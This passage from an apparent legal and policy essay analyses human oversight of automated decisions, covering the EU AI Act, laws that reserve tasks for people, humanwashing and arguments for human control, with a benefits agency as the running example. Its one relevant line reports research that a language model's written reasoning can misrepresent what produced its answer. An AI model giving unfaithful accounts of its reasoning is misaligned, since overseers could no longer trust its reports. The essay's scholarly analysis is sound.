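The conclusion about the Fitts list is the least secure part of the argument. Koulu describes the old premise as the belief that one can clearly separate what people do from what technology does, and put people in charge. The list separates the two but does not put people in charge. Applied literally, it would take a decision away from a caseworker who made more mistakes than the software. Under the EU documents, people would keep control even if the machine performed better.

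One sentence in the guidelines uses the engineers' vocabulary, referring to the "allocation of functions between humans and AI systems". But it says designers should leave people a meaningful choice, and does not mention who performs better. The documents therefore repeat the list's assumption that human and machine work can be kept apart, but not its assumption that work should be assigned by ability.

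Koulu also argues that the list survives because everyone who writes about automation still refers to it, even if only to criticise it. But these references do not show that people still accept the list, since textbooks also discuss refuted theories.

Her second explanation does not assume that policy-makers are ignorant of the research. Human control may serve to make decisions legitimate rather than to correct them. The law recognises only people, and organisations it treats as persons, as decision-makers. It ties the justification of a decision to human beings even when the decision came from an organisation's routines. A caseworker's signature on an automated refusal preserves the appearance that a person made the decision. It can also help to justify more automation, because the ministry can buy the software and still present the results as human decisions.

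Koulu also considers human control politically convenient. Legislators can create a right to oversight and leave engineers to design the controls, which is much easier than a long public argument about who holds power in society. All this would explain why oversight remains popular even where it fails. But Koulu offers this explanation tentatively, and the three documents cannot confirm it because they do not record why officials preferred this solution to others.

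### Laws that add or remove a person

Jones concluded from five cases that adding or removing a person often backfires. The oldest is an American law of 1893 that required automatic couplers on freight cars to reduce deaths and injuries among railway workers. In 1894, one employee in 428 died and one in 33 was injured. After the railways had complied, the figures were one in 357 and one in 19, an increase of about 20% in the death rate and about 74% in the injury rate.

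Jones thinks this happened because Congress automated a task without considering how workers would interact with the new equipment and with each other. Deaths and injuries fell by 75% between 1920 and 1940, after the railways had adopted broader safety programmes. But the figures cover accidents of every kind, so they cannot show that the couplers caused the earlier rise. Her traffic camera example has a clearer mechanism. Fewer drivers run red lights where there is a camera, but drivers also brake differently, and there is growing evidence that this causes more rear-end collisions.

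Jones also includes Europe's 1995 rule on automated decisions, the predecessor of Article 22 of the GDPR. It let people ask for treatment outside the system that processed everyone else. She thinks this undermines equal treatment and helps the people officials have always favoured. In the benefits agency, a confident claimant might persuade a caseworker where a shy one would not. This could well happen, but Jones gives no figures on who used the right or what they gained, so she has not shown that it did.

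Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call a closely related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after another name for the Fitts list. Policy-makers make this mistake when they add a person to supply something a machine lacks, such as flexibility, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both and no new weaknesses. A confusing screen or a badly timed handover can cause failures that neither the person nor the machine would have caused alone.

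Trusting people over a machine can make a system more dangerous, even when there is good reason to do so. This happened before a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the American destroyer USS John McCain. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but the print was so small that neither helmsman noticed the mistake.

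The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it reasoned that software is consistent and caseworkers understand context, and so added a two-minute review. In two minutes, the caseworker would contribute little context. She might still be inconsistent, approving a claim in the morning that she would have refused when she was tired. The agency's decisions could then be inconsistent and still take little account of context.

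### The AI Act as adopted

Crootof and colleagues used the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. They credited it with requiring risk assessments, automatic logs and designs that people can oversee. They objected mainly that it split the duties between the provider and the organisation using the system, so nobody was really responsible for how people and software worked together. That organisation's only oversight duty was to follow the provider's instructions. It did not have to train overseers, give them authority or arrange their schedules to prevent fatigue.

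They also thought the draft did more to increase the overseer's powers than to address known human weaknesses, which could overload her and set her up to take the blame. They doubted that anyone could verify whether an overseer was protecting fundamental rights, since people disagree about what counts as fair.

The adopted Act addresses some of this, because Article 26 gives deployers their own duties towards overseers. But it has no specific rule on fatigue or workload, and it still divides the duties between two organisations. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise the same division in the final text. They also find no provisions on organisation-level oversight or on how long human oversight should last, and warn that explaining a system's output can lead people to rely on it too much.

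Article 14 of the Act names automation bias, as did the draft published a year after Koulu's article, so her claim that EU policy ignores the research does not hold for the Act. Article 14 also lists abilities that overseers must have, so having a person present is not enough. The stated purpose of oversight in the 2019 guidelines was to protect human autonomy, whereas Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. However, the Act makes only light use of the research, because it requires awareness of automation bias but not its prevention.

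By 2025, an EU body was making much the same criticism as Koulu. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses several assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong or too optimistic:

- The system will meet only the conditions that its designers expected.
- It will hand unusual cases over to a person.
- Automated advice does not influence a person's judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
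- The person has real authority to disagree.
- People and machines work better together.

Most of these could fail in the benefits agency. Software trained mainly on employees' claims might give a self-employed person an unreliable score without warning the caseworker, who would then have no reason to treat the claim differently. The EDPS wants systems to detect such cases and alert a person.

The EDPS illustrates the influence of automated advice with a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. On supervision, the EDPS describes software that the police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the software. Where people rely heavily on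 a system's recommendations, the EDPS thinks the organisation should presume that the system is operating by itself and set up effective oversight on that basis.

Formal authority may also have little effect if a caseworker fears the consequences of overriding a score that later proves right. In some arrangements, nobody outside the organisation has any authority. When the English exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

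The EDPS refers to the MABA-MABA trap by name when discussing the assumption that people and machines work better together. It is right to reject this assumption as a general rule, although some combinations do outperform both people and machines working alone. The EDPS paper offers no legal interpretation, so it does not change what Article 14 requires, but it is strong evidence that EU institutions know about the research.

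Koulu's account of the research has therefore held up well, though the evidence shows that oversight often fails, not that it must. Her criticism of policy was mostly right about the 2018 and 2019 documents, but only part of it applies to the Act. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to test the software and its overseers together. In this respect, the Act still treats people and machines as separate parts, as the Fitts list does, but unlike the list, it does not divide the work by comparing their abilities.

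### Reasons for a person other than catching errors

A legislator could reply that most of this research tests whether people improve a system's decisions, and that better decisions are only one reason to involve them. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for people in such systems. The table applies six of them to the benefits agency.

| Role | Example in the benefits agency | What the role needs |
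|---|---|---|
| Corrective | The caseworker reverses a refusal because illness explains the missed appointments | Time, relevant facts and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | Staff keep paying claims when the software breaks down | Skills that staff still practise, and a way to work without the software |
| Justificatory | The caseworker explains a refusal to the claimant | Insight into how the software reached its result, but not necessarily the power to change it |
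| Dignitary | The claimant can put her case to a human being | At least a person who listens, and perhaps one who can act on what she hears |
| Accountability | A named official answers for the refusal | The power, information, judgement and time to make the decision |
| Friction | Payments stop only after a person has approved each suspension | A process that prevents approval in bulk |

The other three roles need less from the person. An interface role means helping people use the system, for instance by entering a claimant's answers. A "warm body" role means keeping a job for a human, whether or not she improves anything. In a stand-in role, the person serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.

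The corrective role covers more than factual mistakes. A score may be reasonable for most people who miss appointments but wrong for this claimant, or statistically accurate but still reflect a bias that society rejects. Crootof and colleagues use MIDAS, the fraud detection software of Michigan's unemployment agency, to show what can happen without human correction. It accused people automatically and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had also reviewed the case. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

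Human review apparently helped a great deal in Michigan, but the software was so bad that almost any review would have helped. Even a reviewer who tossed a coin would have removed far more errors than she added. The case is a strong argument against letting such software accuse people by itself, but it provides little evidence about whether a caseworker would improve software that is right 95% of the time.

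The justificatory role is closest to Koulu's suspicion about legitimacy. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved, though the source of the data mattered much more. If people trust a decision more because a human was involved, an agency can gain legitimacy even when that person's explanation is wrong. For example, a caseworker who does not know why a score is high can still invent a plausible reason.

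Supporters of the dignitary role disagree about what it requires. Some hold that a human decision is more respectful in itself, so the caseworker's presence matters even if she changes nothing. Others value what she does, such as hearing the claimant's side or considering the claimant's circumstances, so on their view a caseworker who has no time to listen does not protect the claimant's dignity.

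The roles can conflict. A caseworker who spends twenty minutes listening to a claimant may treat her with respect but decide less accurately than the software. People may also use one role to defend another, as when a profession that wants to protect its jobs argues that its members are needed to catch errors. If nobody questions this argument, legislators may never consider requiring better software. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state what the person is there to do, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person is succeeding.

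This reply defends Article 22 of the GDPR better than it defends Article 14 of the AI Act. The Commission originally justified the rule behind Article 22 partly by people's interest in taking part in decisions about them, an interest that does not depend on accuracy. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks, so it is fair to judge it by whether overseers reduce them. Because those risks include risks to fundamental rights, Crootof and colleagues thought that the draft was also meant to protect dignity. But if the agency has to infer this purpose, it cannot easily tell whether to look for overseers who are good at finding mistakes or at listening to claimants.

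### The charge of humanwashing

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently have only a stand-in role. In 2026, critics call it "humanwashing" when an organisation uses a person's nominal involvement to make an automated system look more controlled than it is. The term is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The benefits agency would be humanwashing if its letters said a caseworker had carefully considered each claim when she had approved them fifty at a time.

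Accusing an agency of humanwashing is more serious than calling its caseworker a rubber stamp. "Rubber stamp" describes how she works, which her managers may not know about, while "humanwashing" means that the agency benefits from a false impression. To support the accusation, a critic would need to compare what the agency tells the public with what it knows. The accusation is fair if most reviews take fifteen seconds according to the agency's own logs and it keeps sending the same letters. If the agency has never measured the time, negligence may be a better description.

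Legislators can give a false impression too. Crootof and colleagues consider a rule requiring a person to be involved when police use facial recognition. That person might catch some mistaken matches if she had the training and independence. But she would probably not make the police more accountable or reduce their power to watch people, and Crootof and colleagues think critics could plausibly call such a rule "ethics washing". The researcher Ben Green similarly argues that requirements for human oversight in government often legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

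### Regulating the institution or the whole system

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. Like Bainbridge, he sees a basic problem in asking people to check systems meant to improve on human performance. As Crootof and colleagues describe his proposal, policy-makers should first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate for the task. Before an agency adopts one, it or the vendor should also have to evaluate whether people can work with the algorithm as intended.

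For the benefits agency, this would move the main test from the caseworker's review of each file to the agency's decision to buy the software. If a trial showed that caseworkers with two minutes for each file missed most of the misleading scores, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard. It would have to allow more time, find another safeguard or do without the software. This puts responsibility on people who can change the arrangement. Its weakness is that an institution can produce a token evaluation as easily as a caseworker can produce a token review, so somebody independent would have to check the trial.

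Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the person and the machine as a single system, using models from industries where accidents kill people. American railway rules require designers of certain train control systems to allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. The system must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least thirty minutes at a time, warn her early enough to act, and explain its actions. Displays may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.

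The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but an instrument had wrongly shown an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. Since then, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required certain applicants for construction permits to submit a control room design that reflects current knowledge of human factors. Its 563 pages of guidelines on how people interact with plant systems cover topics including displays, alarms and workstations.

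The benefits agency could borrow the written assumptions, though it does not need a rule about colours. It might record that it expects caseworkers to catch 60% of wrong scores if they have ten minutes for each file, then test this every year. If they caught only 30%, the agency would know its safeguard was much weaker than it had assumed. Without such a record, it could decide afterwards that any result was good enough.

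Rules as detailed as those for railways are expensive, and they work best when everyone agrees on what counts as failure. A train crash is much easier to recognise than an unfair refusal. Crootof and colleagues accept that the effort will not always be worthwhile and that other measures may serve the purpose better. For example, audits can find patterns of error, and a right to contest decisions can protect dignity. If the agency could afford either a two-minute review of every file or a quick appeal to someone with time to read the doctor's letter, but not both, the appeal might do more for a claimant, provided she knew she could appeal.

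## Tasks that law and guidance already reserve for people

A reserved task is one that a rule requires a person to perform, however well a machine could do it. EU law, national laws and international guidance reserve tasks through three kinds of rule. A decision rule requires a person to make the decision, though software may help. A confirmation rule lets software reach a result, but the result has no effect until a person confirms it. A ban forbids using a machine for the task, even if a person checks its work.

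In the benefits agency, a law requiring a caseworker to decide each claim herself would be a decision rule. A law that let software draft refusals but required her to approve each one would be a confirmation rule. A law against scoring claimants for fraud would be a ban.

### Court decisions

Under Recital 61 of the AI Act, AI may support judges but not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This decision rule is weak because a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot impose a duty by itself. The binding part of the Act only applies a high-risk classification to AI that helps judges interpret facts and law.

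The recital justifies the high-risk label by citing possible effects on democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and the risks of bias, error and opacity. It gives no separate reason for leaving the final decision to a person. Bias, error and opacity cannot fully explain that position, since better software might reduce all three and the recital makes no exception for such software.

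Italy has a binding version of this rule. Article 15 of its Law 132 of 2025 reserves to magistrates, who in Italy include judges and prosecutors, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The article is more precise than the recital because it covers the steps that lead to a judgment. For example, an Italian judge may not let software decide which witness to believe, even if she writes the rest of the judgment herself. Like the recital, the article doesn't explain why these decisions are reserved for people.

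Both rules leave room for software that drafts judgments. The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include one that analyses the parties' submissions, finds the relevant law and drafts the ruling with its reasoning. Such a system is legal if it meets the high-risk requirements, and so is software that drafts small-claims decisions. A judge who signs forty of these drafts in an afternoon has legally taken forty decisions, but she does much the same work as she would under a confirmation rule.

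Courts may also ask these judges to oversee the software, since they already review each of its outputs. The judges would then have the same double role as a caseworker who also oversees the fraud score. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on the AI Act, examines what this would mean for judges' professional responsibilities.

### How Article 6(3) divides tasks

Article 6(3) of the AI Act contains the most detailed official division of tasks. It exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk rules, and a system can qualify for the exemption if it does one of four kinds of work. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's draft guidelines and its draft examples for courts.

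| Exempt work | Example that could qualify | Similar work that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving finished human work | Pointing out factual questions that a judge's draft does not address | Suggesting how to answer them |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
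| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the law and internal guidance relevant to a benefit decision | Recommending a result for a particular claim |

Software that sorts, searches and checks can therefore be exempt from most of the Act's duties, while software that evaluates a case cannot. This resembles the Fitts list, which gave routine work to machines and judgement to people, but the test in Article 6(3) is whether the software materially influences a decision, not how well it performs. Software that always recommended the right result would still be high-risk.

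Article 6(3) mostly divides tasks without reserving any for people. Software may evaluate cases if the provider and deployer meet the high-risk duties. The exception is the confirmation rule in the condition on past decisions. If software finds that an official's decision differs from earlier ones, nobody may change the decision on that basis without proper human review. The Commission's draft guidelines call this review "meaningful and comprehensive", so the reviewer has to consider what the official considered as well as the software's result.

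The exemption exists because a system that does not affect the substance of a decision is unlikely to do much harm. Such systems can be hard to identify. The Commission's draft examples classify software that builds a chronology from the evidence in a case as not high-risk, on the grounds that it only organises the evidence. But a chronology has to leave some events out, and a judge who relies on it may never learn of them.

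Providers cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. Software that only groups the facts of similar cases could be exempt, but if the same product also finds precedents and suggests text for the judgment, the Commission assesses the product as a whole.

The Commission can also change the four conditions. To add one, it needs concrete and reliable evidence that some Annex III systems do not pose a significant risk, and the change must not lower the overall level of protection. Evidence that software evaluates claims better than officials do would not be enough by itself.

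### Policing and border checks

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, bans AI systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

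Recital 42 bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, which requires the authorities to judge people on what they have actually done. That reason applies equally to a police officer who predicts crime from someone's nationality and car. By the recital's reasoning, nobody should make such predictions, so the ban does not reserve them for people. It covers only AI because the Act regulates only AI.

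The ban might affect the benefits agency in a country where benefit fraud is a crime. A score based on undeclared income would be easier to defend than one based only on a claimant's age, nationality and family situation.

Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

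Once the system is running, Article 5(3) forbids decisions "based solely on the output" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person. This is closest to a confirmation rule, because police need more than a match before they arrest somebody. But unlike the Act's two-person check on biometric matches, it does not mention a human, so evidence from another machine might be enough on a literal reading. The Act gives no reason for this rule, but Recital 32 justifies the wider restrictions on real-time systems partly by their immediate effects and the limited opportunity to check or correct results.

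The Court of Justice of the European Union gave fuller reasons in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, which concerned airline passenger data. Under a 2016 directive, national authorities automatically compare passengers' data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A confirmation rule then requires someone to review each match individually "by non-automated means" before the authority passes it to the police or another body that could act on it.

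The Court stressed how often the automated comparison was wrong. In 2018 and 2019, human review showed that at least five out of six people the comparison had identified were false matches. The Court required member states to give reviewers clear and precise criteria. It also expected the authorities to prefer the reviewer's result to the automated one where appropriate. This partly answers Bainbridge's question of whose answer to accept when a person and a computer disagree.

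The Court also held that authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention and review, because the directive requires authorities to set their criteria in advance. It added that a passenger may be unable to challenge a result effectively in court if nobody can understand why the program flagged her. That concern would remain even if false matches became rare.

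### Platform workers' accounts

Article 10(5) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. A platform cannot avoid this requirement by obtaining the worker's consent, even though consent can justify an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

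Article 10(5) reserves for people only some of the decisions that significantly affect workers, although Lexgo's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them* describes the rule as covering all of them. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo also use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks and set pay (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Software can still do these tasks, but workers gain rights to information and to human review of significant decisions.

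The boundary may be hard to apply. Suppose a platform's software cuts a courier's offers from thirty a day to two but leaves her account open. She has lost nearly all her income, so she could argue that the cut harms her as much as a suspension and that a person should have made the decision. The platform would probably reply that it was only assigning tasks.

The directive's first article lists transparency, fairness, human oversight, safety and accountability among its aims. Article 10(5) does not explain why a person must make the decision to close a worker's account even though software may set the worker's pay. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that workers can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their account, which is a plausible reason for treating account closures differently.

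Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 did so on time, according to an EUobserver count cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026): Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, without Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

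Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country passes a law implementing it. France is still drafting its law, so if an app there suspends a courier automatically, she can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR but not yet on the directive's stricter rule.

### The reserve of humanity in public administration

Spanish and Italian lawyers use the term "reserve of humanity" for the idea that officials, not software, must make some public decisions. The Spanish legal scholar Juli Ponce Solé argued in 2019 that these should include discretionary decisions, in which the law leaves the official a choice. His main reason was that software lacks the empathy needed to weigh the interests of the people affected. On this view, software could apply a rule that pays €120 for each child, but a caseworker would have to decide whether to waive a debt because of hardship.

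Spanish law follows this only in part. Law 40 of 2015 allows fully automated administrative acts if the administration has named the bodies responsible for matters such as programming, supervision and appeals. A stricter Catalan law of 2010 permits automation only for acts that can be programmed using objective criteria. Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, a non-binding government text from 2021, reserves discretionary decisions for people unless a law allows automation with adequate safeguards.

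Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took a different approach in judgment 8472 of 2019. Teachers had challenged an algorithm that assigned them to schools, in some cases far from home. The court saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, but it held that every decision process must include a person who can check, validate or reject the automated result. It used the English term "human in the loop" for this requirement, which it based largely on the GDPR right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

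The Spanish doctrine requires a person to make discretionary decisions, whereas the Italian judgment requires that a person be able to confirm or reject any algorithmic decision, discretionary or not. At the benefits agency, software could grant routine claims alone under the Spanish doctrine, but a caseworker would have to decide hardship cases. The Italian judgment would allow software to propose results in both kinds of case, as long as a person could reject them.

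Under Article 14 of Italy's Law 132, public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions. A person keeps the power to decide and sole responsibility for the result. Article 7 similarly leaves medical decisions to doctors.

### American state laws

American states often reserve tasks for particular professions. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This confirmation rule applies only to refusals, so an insurer may still approve treatment automatically.

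Seven US states passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or payment, according to *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

Illinois went further in 2025 with a psychotherapy law that bans AI systems from making therapeutic decisions by themselves or communicating with clients as a therapist would. The law also has a confirmation rule, which lets a therapist use AI to produce a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems.

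Rinehart considers professional licences the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for a licence. He also discusses rules that require a person to be present, such as the American requirement for two crew members on a freight train. These rules reserve a job rather than a task, since the train cannot run without the second crew member even though she may do almost nothing on an ordinary journey.

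### Life and death decisions

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The Recommendation states that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". It also calls for "final human determination" when a decision's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. Its reason is that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability.

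The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, which the Recommendation does not list. Some exceptions seem necessary. For example, a car's emergency brake may have to act before the driver can decide.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The United States, Britain and France made a political commitment in 2022 to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that called for further talks, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

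### The rules compared

Several of these rules apply only when the result would harm someone. A platform can open a courier's account automatically but not close it, and an Arizona insurer can approve a treatment automatically but not refuse it. Differences in ability between people and software would not explain this pattern, since software that can recognise a good claim can already tell it from a bad one. Lawmakers seem more concerned with what happens to a person when the software is wrong. The passenger data judgment is unusual in relying on a measured error rate.

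| Rule | Kind | Reason in the text or doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 61: judges' final decisions | Decision, not binding | None specific to this sentence |
| Italy, Law 132, Article 15: judicial decisions | Decision | None in the article |
| AI Act, Article 6(3): changing a completed assessment because software found a deviation | Confirmation; the other exempt tasks are not reserved | Systems that do not influence decisions pose little risk |
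| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d): predicting crime solely from profiling | Ban | Presumption of innocence |
| AI Act, Article 5(3): authorising real-time facial recognition | Decision | Use must be necessary and proportionate |
| AI Act, Article 5(3): acting on a real-time match | Confirmation, though the text does not mention a person | None specific; recital 32 mentions limited time for checks |
| C-817/19: passing on passenger data matches | Confirmation | Many false matches |
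| C-817/19: self-learning systems that change the criteria | Ban | Criteria must be set in advance, and passengers must be able to challenge results |
| Platform Work Directive: closing or suspending an account | Decision | General aims, including fairness and accountability |
| Spanish reserve of humanity: discretionary decisions | Decision, unless a law allows automation | Software lacks empathy |
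| Italian Council of State: algorithmic public decisions | Confirmation | GDPR right concerning solely automated decisions |
| Italy, Law 132, Article 14: decisions by public bodies | Decision | A person must remain responsible |
| Arizona: refusing treatment as medically unnecessary | Confirmation | Refusals need independent medical judgement |
| Illinois: conducting psychotherapy | Ban; confirmation for treatment plans | Protection from unqualified providers |
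| UNESCO: life and death decisions | Decision, not binding | AI cannot replace human responsibility |
| Political commitments on using nuclear weapons | Decision, not binding | Not part of the commitment itself |

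## Arguments for keeping a task under human control

Many rules that reserve a task for people include no reason, and some of the stated reasons would no longer hold if machines made fewer mistakes. There are at least six arguments for leaving a task to a person. While machines are worse than people at the task, all six support leaving it to a person, so it hardly matters which one a legislator has in mind. Once a machine is more accurate than any person, the arguments start to lead to different conclusions.

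Arguments for human control can support different rights. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a right that excludes machines from certain decisions altogether. An argument that justifies a human reviewer may be too weak to justify excluding machines. According to the paper, governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to a human decision.

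### Capability

This argument comes from function allocation and the literal rule that people drew from the Fitts list:

1. Whoever does a task better should do it.
2. People do this task better than machines.
3. Therefore, people should do this task.

One argument for keeping a task under human control is that whoever does it more accurately should do it, and people are more accurate than machines. If caseworkers decide 92% of claims correctly and software decides 88% correctly, this argument favours the caseworkers. If next year's software reaches 95%, the same premise favours the software, even though the caseworkers are as good as ever. The argument therefore weakens whenever machines improve, and eventually it supports removing people.

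The philosopher James Moor accepted that competence should usually settle whether to delegate a decision to a computer. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) treats that competence as an empirical matter. A computer's record is enough to judge it when standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but people also have to examine its reasons when standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could cite the rules behind its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

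Moor's test would help with judgements that can't be checked against a known correct answer, such as whether €600 from a claimant's brother is a gift or income. But it is less reliable for current language models than it was for MYCIN. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what produced its answer. A good explanation may show that a particular decision is defensible without showing that the model will decide the next claim in the same way.

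A defender of the capability argument can reply that accuracy is only part of doing a task well. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flawed human decisions are not reason enough to use machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This may be right, but it shifts the argument from capability to how the state ought to treat claimants. If a caseworker should decide because she can respond to hardship with compassion, her error rate no longer settles the matter.

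### Stakes and irreversibility

1. Nobody can undo certain mistakes, such as an eviction that costs a family its home.
2. The more serious and lasting a mistake would be, the more important it is to avoid it.
3. People are less likely than machines to make such mistakes.
4. Therefore, people should make the decisions with the highest stakes.

*AllotNet* (2026), a paper about a model for distributing humanitarian aid, allows the model to queue cases for human review, but the model "may not reject anyone on its own". The paper's reason is that technology can change work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but should do so slowly where someone could lose their aid.

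The third premise is the capability argument again. High stakes make accuracy more important, so they are a reason to use whichever decides more accurately, a person or software. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of families who face eviction and software wrongly refuses 2%, leaving 1,000 such cases to caseworkers means 20 more families lose their homes.

The best reply to the claim that software is more accurate is that an average error rate does not show how mistakes are distributed. A faulty update can make software repeat the same mistake in every office at once, whereas a hundred caseworkers rarely all make the same mistake. For very rare events, there may also be too few cases to establish whether software or people are more accurate. For example, 500 ordinary nights at a chemical plant do not show how its control system would handle an accident that has never happened.

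These are good reasons to check a decision independently and to delay any irreversible step. The benefits agency could keep paying a family for a month while someone re-examined a refusal. But the independent check could be a second program that another company built from different data, so the argument supports human control only if people are the best check available.

### Responsibility

1. When a decision harms someone, a person must answer for it.
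2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. Only a person who decided the case can answer for the decision.
4. Therefore, a person must decide each case.

Moor would have agreed with the second premise, because he thought that a computer can cause harm but is not legally or morally responsible, and that "one cannot sue a computer". The third premise is false. A minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions she never saw, and a car manufacturer answers for brake failures in cars that its employees were not driving. Moor held that people who delegate decisions must keep asking how competent the computer is and why using it is better than using a person. He feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

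Requiring a person to decide every case can even weaken responsibility. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews the draft and signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she has to revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy. Every ruling has a human signature, but signing is the easiest option for a busy referee. She may then take the blame for a result she barely influenced, a position known as a "moral crumple zone".

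A claimant can fairly demand that somebody answer for her own case, beyond a minister's assurance that the software is right 98% of the time. An official can meet this demand after the software has decided, as long as he has the records, the time and the power to reverse the decision. Responsibility therefore requires a named person in charge of the system and someone to look into disputed cases, but it does not require a person to decide the undisputed ones.

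### Dignity and individual justice

1. When the state makes a serious decision about a person, it owes her a judgement on her own case by someone who can understand her.
2. A machine cannot give her that kind of judgement.
3. Therefore, a person must make the decision.

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) appeals to dignity to argue that people should keep the final say, or at least review the result, when a decision affects someone's liberty or opportunities in life. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, went further in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, arguing that computers should never make important decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. According to the SSRC's summary of the book, he distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, from choosing, which takes judgement and can involve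 emotion.

Weizenbaum objected to computers making decisions in law and psychiatry even if those decisions were accurate. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he allowed that computers might reach "correct" decisions in these fields, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may know little about a community's customs and still treat its patients better than anyone who lives there. Moor also found Weizenbaum's use of "bases" unclear. If he meant the reasons a computer gives, a computer might one day give better reasons than a judge.

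This is a good answer to anyone who thinks computers can never judge well. It works less well against the view that a claimant should have a judge who knows what it is like to be ill or afraid, because a computer could give excellent reasons without knowing that. People who hold this view still have to explain why this knowledge matters when it would not change the result.

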